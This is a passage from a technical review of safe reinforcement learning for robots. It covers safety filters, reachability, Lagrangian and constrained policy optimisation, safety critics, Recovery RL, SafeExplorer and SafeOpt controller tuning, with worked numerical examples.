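Thumm and colleagues therefore change the action earlier. Before the robot begins an action that would later trigger emergency braking, their method tries random alternatives until one passes the check, or moves the target to a nearby point that the robot can reach safely. They report zero violations, few emergency stops and high performance. Because the constraint-manifold formula is an explicit calculation, a learner can also backpropagate through it to compute how changing its action would change the robot's motion. Doing this with a quadratic program requires a special, slower solver.

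The method of Cao and colleagues, AutoSafe, replaces the hard switch with a gradual blend:

$$\tilde a = (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{learner}} + \lambda\,a_{\text{safe}} .$$

The weight $\lambda$ is zero deep inside the safe set and rises to one at its edge, where the fallback controller has full control. A learned parameter between 1 and 25 sets how late the weight rises. Halfway to the edge, the weight is 0.38 at the parameter's lowest value and a few millionths at its highest. The blend also reduces exploration, cutting the variance of the learner's random trials to a quarter at $\lambda = 0.5$. The engineer has to supply a linear model of the robot. An optimisation run in advance uses this model to produce the fallback controller and an ellipsoid of states within which it can keep the robot. The blended action itself is not certified. The guarantee depends on the fallback controller taking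 over in time and on the linear model being accurate enough, and the occasional violations at zero margin show that these conditions were not always met.

AutoSafe (2026) also trained a policy on a physical cart-pole, using a filter to enforce safety. An on-board Raspberry Pi computer applied the policy 50 times a second, and a workstation periodically sent updated versions. In three runs, the policy improved while relying less and less on the fallback controller, and Cao and colleagues report that the interaction was safe throughout. However, the cart-pole is one of the simplest machines in the control laboratory, with four state variables and one action.

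A learner that always relies on the filter is still safe while the filter stays on, so the objection is more about performance than safety. Removing the filter after training becomes a safety problem, because the policy may never have learned what to do without it. Learning without a filter, however, leads to violations. In simulations by Cao and colleagues, a CMDP learner accumulated about 263,000 violations on the quadrotor task, while AutoSafe had none.

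### Computation in high dimensions

Classical reachability analysis stores $V$ on a grid. With 100 points per axis, Fisac and colleagues' two-variable quadrotor model needs 10,000 values. A full model of a quadrotor's flight has about 13 state variables and would need $10^{26}$ values at the same resolution. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that both reachability and Gaussian processes scale poorly, and point to methods that split a robot into loosely connected parts. They used such a split in their own experiment, where another controller handled sideways motion.

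Neural networks can replace the grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) applies a neural solver to a 13-dimensional quadrotor that has to avoid the frame of a gate, where strong thrust and sharp-edged constraints make the usual learning-based solvers unstable. The solver handles the full game, with the disturbance as an opponent, and its errors were about as small as those of a method built for the easier problem without an opponent. High dimension alone is no longer a reason to rule out reachability. However, a network's output is an estimate that lacks the known error bounds of a grid solution. If the network puts $V$ slightly too high near the edge of the safe set, it counts states as safe from which the robot can't recover, so its output needs a separate check.

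The other filters do not use the grid. The quadratic program uses only the current state, and Thumm and colleagues follow only one motion forward, which they consider fast enough for most high-dimensional systems. They demonstrate it with a six-joint arm in an environment shared with people. In the timings of Cao and colleagues, choosing an action took 8 to 9 ms with the quadratic program and 2 to 4 ms without a filter. The quadratic program is therefore fast enough for a robot that acts 50 times a second (20 ms per step), but too slow for their simulated four-legged robot, which acts 200 times a second (5 ms per step). Faster code would probably close this gap, but it would not help with finding the barrier function, which is the harder problem for a robot with many joints.

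### Barriers learned from data

Guerrier and colleagues give two reasons for learning barrier functions instead of writing them by hand: writing one takes a lot of expertise, and the engineer rarely knows how large the safe set could be. The usual approach trains a neural network $h$ on sampled states to meet three conditions. It should be positive at states labelled safe and negative at states labelled unsafe, and at each sampled state some available action should satisfy $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$. Without the third condition, $h$ would only classify states as safe or unsafe. Testing that condition requires a model of the dynamics or recorded transitions.

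A network that meets all three conditions on its samples can still fail between or beyond them. Suppose the car's data contain only speeds up to 2 m/s, where it needs 0.67 m to stop. A network that fits a straight line to the stopping distance is correct at 2 m/s and overcautious at lower speeds, so it appears safe on all the data. At 3 m/s the line gives 1 m, but the car needs 1.5 m. The filter would then approve the car travelling at 3 m/s when it is 1.2 m from the wall, although a crash is certain.

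Labels are a further difficulty because expert demonstrations, on which Guerrier and colleagues concentrate, supply many safe states and hardly any unsafe ones. The learner then has to assume that whatever the expert avoided is dangerous, which makes the filter as cautious as the expert. Alternatively, a robot can use reinforcement learning to estimate the value function $V$ of the reachability game from experience. This function is itself a barrier, as *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* states. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* goes further and learns the filter without a dynamics model. Both methods still require knowledge of which states are failures.

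Learning works best when the unknown part of the safety function is geometry. In earlier work that Liu and colleagues describe, a network learned the distance from any point to the surface of a person or a shelf, and the constraint-manifold method used this distance as its constraint. A mobile robot with an arm could then hold a cup upright near a person without touching them, or reach into the shelf. The training data came from shapes, which can be measured without collisions, and the engineer still specified that the distance must stay positive.

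## Learning safety from observed costs and failures

When a danger is geometric, an engineer can require a distance to stay positive, but many dangers have no such formula. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot taking a carton of milk out of a fridge. Nobody can write down every grip and push that would tip the carton over, and if the robot sees through a camera, its state is an image of thousands of numbers. But anyone can recognize a spill after it happens.

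For safety information, some methods need only a cost that a sensor, a simulator or a person returns after the robot acts. The engineer supplies neither the dynamics nor a safety function that a computer can evaluate in advance, so the same algorithm can run on an arm, a car or a walking robot. Many of these methods need only a yes-or-no label, which Thananjeyan and colleagues point out is easier to provide than a graded cost. Ray, Achiam and Amodei note in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a cost can also carry over from one task to another, since a cost for striking a person applies whatever the robot is building.

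### Lagrangian methods

The simplest approach goes back to subtracting points for unsafe behaviour, but lets the algorithm find the size of the penalty. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a policy, $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected total cost and $d$ for the budget. A Lagrangian method solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

The number $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed $\lambda$ this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$, so $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. After each round of learning, the algorithm measures the average cost and adjusts the price with a step size $\alpha$:

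$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big).$$

If the budget is 25, the robot's average cost is 75 and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the penalty weight rises by 0.5. It keeps rising until the cost falls to the budget, and it drops when the cost is below the budget. The engineer chooses a budget, which is a limit on the average cost, instead of a penalty weight whose effect is unknown until somebody has tried it.

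*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) explains that this procedure is exact under conditions that hold for problems with finitely many states and actions. In those problems, the right multiplier leads to the best policy within the budget. The guarantee applies on average, and only once training has converged. Before then, while $\lambda$ is still too low, the robot exceeds the budget. With neural networks the conditions no longer hold exactly, so even the final policy meets the budget only approximately.

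A policy can also meet the budget on average and still fail badly in some episodes. Suppose each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. If the robot is unsafe at every step of 1 episode in 100 and safe in the rest, the average cost per episode is 10, which meets a budget of 25. The update then lowers $\lambda$ because the average is below the budget. Such episodes could become as frequent as 1 in 40 without breaking the constraint.

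The algorithm also has to estimate the average cost from a batch of episodes. Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps for their simpler robots, which is 30 episodes of 1,000 steps. If 1 episode in 100 is bad, about 74% of such batches contain no bad episode and have a measured cost of zero. A batch with one bad episode has an average cost of 33, which is over the budget. The multiplier therefore falls in most rounds and jumps in the others, although the policy's true cost is 10 throughout. Larger batches would reduce these swings but require more trials between updates.

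### Constrained policy optimization

A Lagrangian method reacts to constraint violations, while constrained policy optimization (CPO) tries to prevent them by checking each policy change before making it. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) shows that solving a particular optimization problem exactly yields updates guaranteed to improve the reward and satisfy the constraints. Doing so is impractical for a neural network, so people run an approximation.

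*Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) describes the approximation. CPO replaces the reward and the cost with straight-line estimates around the current policy, and it allows only new policies close to the current one. With $\theta_k$ for the current parameters of the network, it solves

$$\max_{\theta}\ g^{\top}(\theta - \theta_k) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\theta_k) + b^{\top}(\theta - \theta_k) \le d, \quad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^{\top} H (\theta-\theta_k) \le \delta .$$

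Here $g$ and $b$ are the slopes of reward and cost. The last condition defines the trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the straight-line approximations to be roughly right. The matrix $H$ measures how much changing the parameters alters the robot's choice of actions, and $\delta$ limits how much the update may alter it.

A policy with a single parameter shows where the error comes from. Suppose a robot's cruising speed is $v$ and its expected cost is $4v^2$, so a budget of 25 allows 2.5 m/s. At 2 m/s, the cost is 16 and its slope is 16. A linear approximation at 2 m/s reaches the budget at 2.56 m/s, where the true cost is 26.3, about 5% over budget. The next update corrects nearly all of the excess. If the trust region instead limits each change to 0.2 m/s, the first update stops at 2.2 m/s, where the approximation gives a cost of 19.2 and the true cost is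 19.4. Small steps keep violations small but slow learning.

If a robot starts well over budget, the trust region may contain no update that satisfies the constraint. At 4 m/s the cost is 64, and the straight-line approximation reaches the budget of 25 only at about 2.8 m/s, far outside the trust region. The algorithm then needs another rule for getting back under budget. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) describes a variant that improves the reward and projects the policy back towards the constraint, so that every update has a solution.

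CPO's guarantee is the strongest of the classical CMDP methods because it applies to every update, not only to the end of training. However, it is approximate and covers only the average cost.

### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of simulated tasks for comparing such methods. Ray and colleagues designed three robots: Point, which turns and drives on a plane; Car, with two driven wheels; and Doggo, with four legs and twelve controls. Each robot has to reach a goal, press the correct button or push a box to a target. Hazardous areas, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects are in its way. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a robot can't succeed by memorizing one safe route. Two levels of difficulty give 18 tasks with constraints, and 9 more without obstacles let researchers check whether an algorithm can learn the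 task at all.

In the experiments, each unsafe step added 1 to the cost, and the limit was 25 per 1,000-step episode. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. Ray and colleagues scaled the results so that proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that here ignored the cost, had an average reward of 1 and exceeded the cost limit by 1. On this scale, CPO had a reward of 0.78 and exceeded the limit by 0.59. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier exceeded it by only 0.026, but its reward fell to 0.24.

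The constrained algorithms therefore lost either most of the reward or much of the safety. On the six tasks with the four-legged robot, the Lagrangian version of PPO earned an average reward of 0.0, although unconstrained PPO had learned to walk there. CPO exceeded its budget on nearly all the tasks, which Ray and colleagues attribute to its approximation errors. Because this contradicted the 2017 results, they infer that the new tasks were harder. The comparison doesn't settle how well CPO works, since they ran each task only three times, tuned the settings by hand and left out a learned failure predictor that the original version used.

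Ray and colleagues also proposed measuring the cost rate, the average cost over all of training. PPO with the multiplier had a cost rate about a quarter of unconstrained PPO's, a much smaller reduction than in the final policy's cost. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark comparisons report only the final policy's reward and cost. For a physical robot, the cost over all of training is the one that matters, because every collision during training counts.

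### Why the violations come first

A learner that starts with no safety information needs an accident, or somebody else's record of one, before it can avoid similar situations. The problem persists after the first accidents. CPO and the Lagrangian version of PPO learn on-policy, so they use data from the current policy and discard it after the update. They use the costs in the latest batch to estimate how a change of policy would affect the cost. If the robot has become safe enough that a batch contains no violations, the estimated effect is zero for every change, including changes that would make the robot dangerous again. Ray and colleagues conclude that standard methods without a memory of past experience must keep meeting unsafe events to learn about them, so they consider methods that store old data or learn a model more promising.

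Even testing whether a robot is safe is risky. A robot that fails in 1% of episodes has about a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300 episodes, so an engineer needs about 300 episodes in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. For a constraint such as "never strike a person", nobody can collect this evidence on the real task.

Proponents of these methods reply that some violations do little harm. A scraped wheel or a toppled block takes a few minutes to put right, and a fall in a simulator damages nothing. These methods suit tasks where the engineer can tolerate early failures but wants few later. The failures can also happen somewhere else, under supervision, before the robot begins the task. The safety layer, safety critics and Recovery RL all take this approach.

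### The learned safety layer

Dalal and colleagues proposed a safety layer in 2018 that, as Kushwaha and colleagues describe it, projects the learner's actions so that they satisfy the constraint. It resembles the safety filters of control engineering, but it learns how actions affect danger from recorded transitions. The robot needs a safety signal $c(s)$ that it can read at every step, such as its nearness to an obstacle, and a limit $C$. A network $g(s)$ predicts how the next reading depends on the action:

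$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^{\top}a .$$

If the predicted reading is above the limit, the layer moves the action by the smallest amount that brings it down. With one constraint active at a time, the solution is a formula:

$$a_{\text{safe}} = a - \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{c(s) + g(s)^{\top}a - C}{g(s)^{\top}g(s)}\right) g(s).$$

Suppose a robot must stay at least 10 cm from a wall, its action is its speed towards the wall, and each step lasts 0.1 s. The signal is 0.1 m minus the distance to the wall, the limit is zero, and $g$ is 0.1. At 20 cm from the wall, the signal is −0.1. If the learner proposes 3 m/s, the predicted signal is 0.2, so the formula reduces the speed by 2 m/s to 1 m/s, and the robot ends the step exactly 10 cm from the wall.

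The calculation predicts only one step ahead, which is a problem for a car controlled through its acceleration. At 3 m/s, the car covers about 30 cm in a step, and an acceleration of 1 m/s² changes that distance by only half a centimetre. The layer therefore lets the car coast until it is 40 cm from the wall, although the car needs 1.5 m to stop. At 35 cm, the formula requires braking at 10 m/s², more than three times what the brakes can deliver. The layer works if the signal responds to the action immediately, or if an engineer chooses a signal that already includes the stopping distance.

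The layer applies its constraint at every step, not to an average over episodes. But the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the learned linear model, and the data for that model must include readings near the limit, where exploration is risky. Ray and colleagues also warn that such corrections can be sensitive to how the engineer encodes the actions, because the encoding determines which safe action is closest.

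### Safety critics

A safety critic looks further ahead than one step. It estimates the chance that the robot will fail at some later time if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then continues with its current policy. Let $c=1$ in a failure state, which ends the episode, and $c=0$ elsewhere. In the form that Thananjeyan and colleagues use, the critic satisfies

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big].$$

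A failure has the value 1. A state certain to lead to failure in one step has the value $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$, and a state certain to lead to it in two steps has $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^2$. Training the network on recorded transitions propagates the failure labels back to the states that led to them, so the critic can estimate a high risk for a fast car near a wall without a model of its brakes. The controller rejects an action, or switches to another policy, when the estimate exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$.

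The discount and the threshold together determine how early the warning comes. Suppose the car drives at 3 m/s, again in steps of 0.1 s, and its policy never brakes. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the warning comes 11 steps before the crash, 3.3 m from the wall, which leaves plenty of room to stop. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.7$, it comes only 3 steps before, at 0.9 m, when the crash is unavoidable. An engineer who picks these two numbers either uses knowledge of the stopping distance or finds it by trial. Thananjeyan and colleagues also found that when the discount was too close to 1, high risk estimates spread over so much of the space that the critic no longer separated safe states from unsafe ones.

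With a discount of 1, the critic estimates the probability of failure over the rest of the episode, so a threshold on its value expresses a joint chance constraint. This is closer to what an engineer wants than a limit on average cost. The guarantee holds only if the estimate is correct, and a network can be badly wrong about states missing from its data. Safety critics therefore provide approximate safety, with no proof that covers training.

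One remedy for uncertain estimates is to train several critics and act on a pessimistic combination. Li, Zanger and colleagues (2026), in *COP-Q*, argue that existing methods apply the pessimism badly. If they reduce the reward estimate and the safety estimate separately, the robot becomes too timid to learn quickly. If they first add the two together, caution about the sum doesn't guarantee caution about safety. COP-Q uses the correlation $\rho$ between the two estimates across the critics. With means $\mu$, standard deviations $\sigma$, equal weights and a caution setting $\beta$, its estimates are

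$$Q'_{\text{safe}} = \mu_{\text{safe}} - \frac{\beta\,\sigma_{\text{safe}}}{\sqrt2}, \qquad Q'_{\text{reward}} = \mu_{\text{reward}} - \frac{\beta\,\sigma_{\text{reward}}}{\sqrt2}\Big(\rho + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\Big).$$

The deduction from the safety estimate is always applied in full, but the deduction from the reward shrinks when the correlation is negative. For a simulated humanoid, Li and colleagues measured an average correlation of −0.41, which halves the reward deduction compared with a correlation of zero.

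Each finished policy then ran for 1,000 test episodes. The humanoid fell 31 times with COP-Q, which is still a failure rate of about 3%, and between 912 and 970 times with three variants of the same underlying algorithm. A one-legged hopper fell 7 times with COP-Q and 16 to 253 times with the others. A four-legged robot, which is hard to tip over, fell 23 times with COP-Q and 21 to 31 times with the others. These counts come from simulation and don't include falls during learning.

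The result also depends on a detailed safety signal. In these tasks, Li and colleagues combined staying upright with forward speed, partly because the critics' estimates differ too little when the signal records only whether the robot is upright. When they used only this yes-or-no label, COP-Q was no safer than the variant with separate critics, and its training became unstable on the hopper and the humanoid. On many physical robots, the learner gets only such a label, so the large advantage on the humanoid may not hold there.

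### Recovery RL

Most of the methods so far train one policy both to do the task and to stay safe, and these aims can conflict. Recovery RL instead trains a task policy only to earn reward and a recovery policy only to reduce risk. A safety critic estimates the risk of the task policy's proposed action. If the estimate is at most $\varepsilon$, the robot takes that action. Otherwise it takes the recovery policy's action.

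The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded examples of violations. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the robot in various spots and steered it into the nearest obstacle. They call such violations controlled because a person can choose to cause them slowly or with a spare carton. The examples need not show anyone completing the task. All three components then continue to learn while the robot practises.

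This arrangement could leave the task policy without useful feedback, as happens to learners behind a safety filter. Recovery RL therefore stores the proposed action together with the outcome of the recovery action, so the task policy is trained as if pushing towards the wall moved the robot away from it. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed the task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods in six simulated tasks. They scored each method by dividing its successes by its violations during training, adding 1 to each count to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. In a task where an arm had to pull out one block without toppling the others, it did well when pretrained on 1,000 recorded transitions instead of the usual 20,000, but much worse without pretraining. A recovery policy that planned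 with a learned model of the dynamics beat one that didn't, which suggests that knowledge of the dynamics helps even when the method doesn't require it.

In most tasks, when the robot violated a constraint, the recovery policy was already in control. The critic had predicted the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't prevent the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest using the critic to call a human supervisor in such cases. They leave formal guarantees to future work, so Recovery RL reduces violations but doesn't guarantee a limit on their number.

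Recovery RL also ran on a physical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot whose expensive, delicate arms are driven by imprecise cables. Using an overhead camera image, the robot had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 mm of a target, from either of two starting positions, without touching obstacles. Recovery RL, a Lagrangian method and a learner without constraints each trained on the robot itself, with three runs per method. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the better alternative.

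This kind of ratio does not show how many collisions occurred. A robot with 59 successes and 19 violations scores 3, as does one with 5 successes and 1 violation. Three runs is also a small sample. Still, the experiment shows that a physical robot can learn from camera images without a formula for the obstacles, provided that touching them is acceptable. The robot touched the plastic obstacles both in the recorded data and during learning.

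Learning on hardware has since spread to walking robots. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers now commonly fine-tune walking policies in the real world. According to the paper, this work relies on careful reward design and on policies robust enough to transfer from simulation, and does not address how a recovery policy affects learning.

### Recovery with a controller that already works

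SafeExplorer addresses that effect for on-policy algorithms such as PPO. These algorithms make an action more likely if good results followed it. When a recovery controller has taken over for part of the episode, PPO would give the learner credit for actions that it didn't choose. Relabelling doesn't solve this, because it is consistent with the off-policy learning in Recovery RL but distorts an on-policy update. SafeExplorer instead counts only the steps at which the learner was in control. Let $J$ be the expected return and $R$ the return of one episode. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the log-probability of the learner's action at step $t$, which points towards parameters that make this action more likely. The weight $m_t$ is 1 while the learner is in control and 0 while the recovery controller is. The update then follows

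$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_{t} m_t\, g_t\Big].$$

The recovery controller's steps still affect the return $R$, but they drop out of the sum because changing the learner's parameters $\theta$ doesn't change what the controller does. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average for the return of the learner and controller together. The proof puts no limit on falls. The learner also imitates the controller, but only in recoveries that succeeded.

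The table shows the average number of falls over all of training, across ten simulated runs. HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged runner, Ant has four legs, and Go1 is a model of a commercial four-legged robot.

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no safety | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

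The three safe methods were about equally safe on HalfCheetah, and CPO matched SafeExplorer's safety on Ant. SafeExplorer earned the highest reward of the three on every robot, with 2,698 on Ant against CPO's 1,153. On Go1 the constrained methods failed to stay within their budget of one fall in 20 episodes. CPO ended up falling in 96% of episodes, more often than PPO with no safety method. The approximation errors that Ray and colleagues saw in CPO on harder robots in 2019 thus remained a problem seven years later. The cost signal may have made matters worse, since a single cost at the moment of the fall gives the learner little information about which earlier step caused it.

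However, the comparison is uneven because SafeExplorer starts with more knowledge. The engineer must define a region around the upright posture and supply a controller that can bring the robot back to it. On Ant, SafeExplorer learned the task even though 8.7% of the controller's interventions ended in a fall. But on another simulated walker, poor recovery controllers led to about three times as many falls as PPO had alone. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore recommend testing, before training on the task begins, how often the controller prevents a fall.

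The recovery controllers also learned in simulation, and the robots fell during that training too. If all these falls are counted against one training run, the reduction in falls compared with PPO shrinks from 255 times to 21 on HalfCheetah, from 43 times to 2 on Ant, and from 21 times to 2.8 on Go1. For Ant, this implies roughly 18,000 falls before the learner started training. An engineer can spread these falls over several tasks by reusing the controller, or confine them to simulation if the controller still works on the real robot.

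## Tuning a working controller without leaving its known-safe settings

SafeExplorer needed a controller that could already catch a falling robot, and the robot still fell while learning. An engineer who already has a working controller for the task itself can keep it and improve only the few numbers that set its behaviour. For example, a drone's position controller has a gain that determines how far the drone tilts for each metre of error. The drone is sluggish if the gain is too low, and it oscillates and may crash if the gain is too high. Engineers usually find a good value by hand.

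Safe Bayesian optimisation automates this search. Bayesian optimisation looks for the best input to a function that is expensive to measure. It fits a statistical model to the measurements so far and uses the model to choose the next one. Here the input is a setting $a$, a list of the controller's adjustable numbers, and a measurement is one trial on the robot. Neither the reward $f(a)$ nor the safety functions $g_i(a)$ are known beforehand, and the robot has to run a trial to measure them. The problem is

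$$\max_a\ f(a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i(a) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i,$$

and every setting tried along the way must also satisfy the constraints. (In this literature, positive values are safe.) A safety function might be the robot's smallest distance to an obstacle during the trial, minus a required clearance. One number then covers every moment of the trial.

The method needs no model of the dynamics. The engineer supplies a first setting that is safe but may perform poorly, and assumes that similar settings behave similarly. Proponents argue that this is enough to learn on the robot itself in a few dozen trials. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the method from constrained Bayesian optimisation, which allows safety violations during the search and requires only the final setting to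 be safe.

### How SafeOpt chooses the next setting

The best-known algorithm is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause were the first to run it on a real robot (*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, 2015). In their version, a single score $J(a)$ measures both the reward and the safety of a setting $a$, and the setting is safe if $J(a) \geq J_{\min}$.

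The algorithm first fits a Gaussian process to the scores measured so far. The engineer chooses a kernel $k(a,a')$, a function that gives the covariance between the scores of two settings. It falls as the settings move apart, and a number called the length scale determines how quickly. With $y$ for the list of measured scores, $K$ for the covariances among the tried settings, $k_a$ for their covariances with a new setting $a$, and $\sigma_\omega$ for the measurement noise, the prediction and its uncertainty are

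$$\mu(a) = k_a^{\top}(K+\sigma_\omega^2 I)^{-1}y, \qquad \sigma^2(a) = k(a,a) - k_a^{\top}(K+\sigma_\omega^2 I)^{-1}k_a .$$

Each setting $a$ has a lower bound $l(a) = \mu(a) - \beta\sigma(a)$ and an upper bound $u(a) = \mu(a) + \beta\sigma(a)$. Berkenkamp and colleagues set $\beta = 2$.

Next, the algorithm collects the safe set, which here contains settings instead of states. A setting belongs to it if even its lower bound reaches the threshold, $l(a) \ge J_{\min}$. Two groups within the safe set are worth a trial:

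- A setting is a possible expander if a good result there would make at least one more setting safe. To test this, the algorithm pretends that it has measured $u(a)$ at the setting and recomputes the lower bounds of the settings outside the safe set.
- A setting is a possible maximiser if its upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound of any safe setting, so it could still turn out to be the best.

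The algorithm picks the setting with the widest interval $u(a) - l(a)$ across both groups, runs it on the robot and updates the model. The most uncertain settings usually lie at the edge of the safe set, so the early trials mostly enlarge it. The search can stop once all remaining intervals are narrow enough, and the algorithm then returns the setting with the highest lower bound.

The original SafeOpt enlarges the safe set with a limit $L$ on how fast the function can change, using the same inequality that Turchetta and colleagues used for their rover. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped $L$, which is hard to specify, and relied on the Gaussian process alone.

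### A drone with six gains

Suppose a drone's controller has one gain with six possible values, from 1 (sluggish) to 6 (violent). Each trial gives a score for how well the drone flies, and any score below 0.2 is unsafe. The engineer knows that gain 1 is safe. The model starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at every gain. It uses the same type of kernel as Berkenkamp and colleagues, with a length scale of four gain steps, so the scores at neighbouring gains have a correlation of 0.93. For simplicity, the measurements have no noise.

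The first trial, at gain 1, scores 1.2. The predicted score for gain 2 is $0.93 \times 1.2 = 1.12$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-0.93^2} = 0.37$. Gain 2 joins the safe set because its lower bound is 0.38. Gain 3 does not, because its lower bound is −0.30. The table shows the measured scores and the bounds after each trial.

| Gain | After trying gain 1 | After trying gain 2 | After trying gain 4 |
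|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.38 to 1.85 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 3 | −0.30 to 2.18 | 1.05 to 2.26 | 1.11 to 1.76 |
| 4 | −0.81 to 2.31 | 0.36 to 2.58 | 1.00 |
| 5 | −1.17 to 2.33 | −0.25 to 2.67 | 0.00 to 1.31 |
| 6 | −1.43 to 2.30 | −0.73 to 2.64 | −0.72 to 1.59 |

The second trial is at gain 2, the only safe gain that is still uncertain, and scores 1.6. Gains 3 and 4 now join the safe set. Either could be the best, and a good result at either would make gain 5 safe. The algorithm chooses gain 4 because its interval is almost twice as wide as gain 3's.

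The third trial, at gain 4, scores only 1.0, which lowers the prediction for gain 5. The lower bound for gain 5 is 0.00, still under the threshold, so the drone does not try it. The next trial would be at gain 3, which could still score higher than gain 2. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser that always tries the gain with the highest upper bound would have gone straight from gain 1 to gain 5.

The drone skipped gain 3, so its safety at gain 4 depended entirely on the assumed smoothness. If its flight had become unstable just above gain 2, it would have crashed at gain 4, where the lower bound was 0.36. A shorter length scale protects against this but slows the search. With a length scale of two gain steps, the lower bound for gain 2 after the first trial is −0.30, so the algorithm could never leave gain 1 unless it had smaller steps to choose from.

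### The guarantee and its conditions

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extends SafeOpt to any number of safety functions separate from the reward. Each function has its own bounds, and a setting counts as safe only if its bounds satisfy every constraint. The paper proves that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every setting the algorithm tries is safe, and after a finite number of trials its best setting is within a chosen error $\epsilon$ of the best one it can safely reach. With $\delta = 0.05$, at least 95% of tuning runs contain no unsafe setting. This is much stronger than the usual CMDP guarantee, because it covers all of learning and limits the chance of even one violation.

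The proof has three main conditions. The first setting must be safe. The measurement noise must be limited, in the sense that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution of known width. And the unknown functions must be smooth enough, which means that a measure of their complexity under the chosen kernel stays below a known bound $B$. The width of the bounds then has to be

$$\beta = B + 4\sigma_\omega\sqrt{\gamma + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)},$$

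where $\gamma$ is the most information that the measurements so far could have given about the functions. A rougher function, noisier measurements or a stricter $\delta$ all call for wider bounds. A variant that Stenger and colleagues describe, LoSBO, needs only a known limit on the rate of change and bounded noise. In practice, engineers usually guess these smoothness bounds.

Without the constant $L$, the safety part of the proof still holds, but there is no longer a proof that the algorithm explores everything it could safely reach. Setting $\beta$ to a constant weakens the guarantee more because, as Berkenkamp and colleagues explain, it roughly limits the probability of failure in each trial instead of over the whole run. With $\beta = 2$, a setting whose lower bound is exactly at the threshold has about a 2.3% chance of being unsafe, even if the model is right. If 30 trials all used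 such settings and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one violation would be about 50%. Most trials lie well inside the safe set, so the real risk is smaller, but the theorem's bound of $\delta$ no longer applies.

The engineer also has to fix the length scale and other model parameters before the first trial. In most uses of Gaussian processes, a program estimates these parameters from the data. Berkenkamp and colleagues advise against this here, because the algorithm uses the model to choose its data, and the resulting bounds may not contain the true function.

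### The quadrotor experiments

The 2015 experiment used a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small commercial quadrotor whose manufacturer does not disclose how its on-board controller works. SafeOpt tuned two gains of an outer controller for motion along one horizontal axis, while separate controllers handled the other directions and the heading. In each trial, the drone's target position moved by 1 m, and the score combined the drone's errors and control effort over 5 seconds. The experimenters deliberately included some combinations of gains that were certain to cause a crash among the 10,000 candidates.

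The drone completed 30 trials, a total of two and a half minutes of scored flight, and none scored below the safety threshold. The first three trials stayed close to the initial gains, the next ones coarsely explored the growing safe set, and the last ones refined the best region. The drone's response was poor with the initial gains and smooth and fast with the final ones. According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, an ordinary Bayesian optimiser would have started with a pair of gains that make the drone unstable.

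A later experiment tuned a nonlinear controller. Its two parameters were a time constant, which sets how quickly the drone corrects an error, and a damping ratio. The score measured only position error, and safety again meant a minimum score. The algorithm chose increasingly aggressive settings because they reduced the error. But these settings also amplified measurement noise, and Berkenkamp and colleagues stopped the experiment after a serious crash. They then added a separate safety function, which required the drone's angular velocity to stay below 0.5 radians per second. With this constraint, the algorithm stopped before reaching the dangerous settings and improved performance by increasing the damping instead.

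SafeOpt works without a formula that predicts which settings are dangerous, but the engineer still has to choose a measurement that warns of danger. Position error was a poor choice because it improved as the drone came closer to crashing. Angular velocity worked because the drone oscillates before it loses control.

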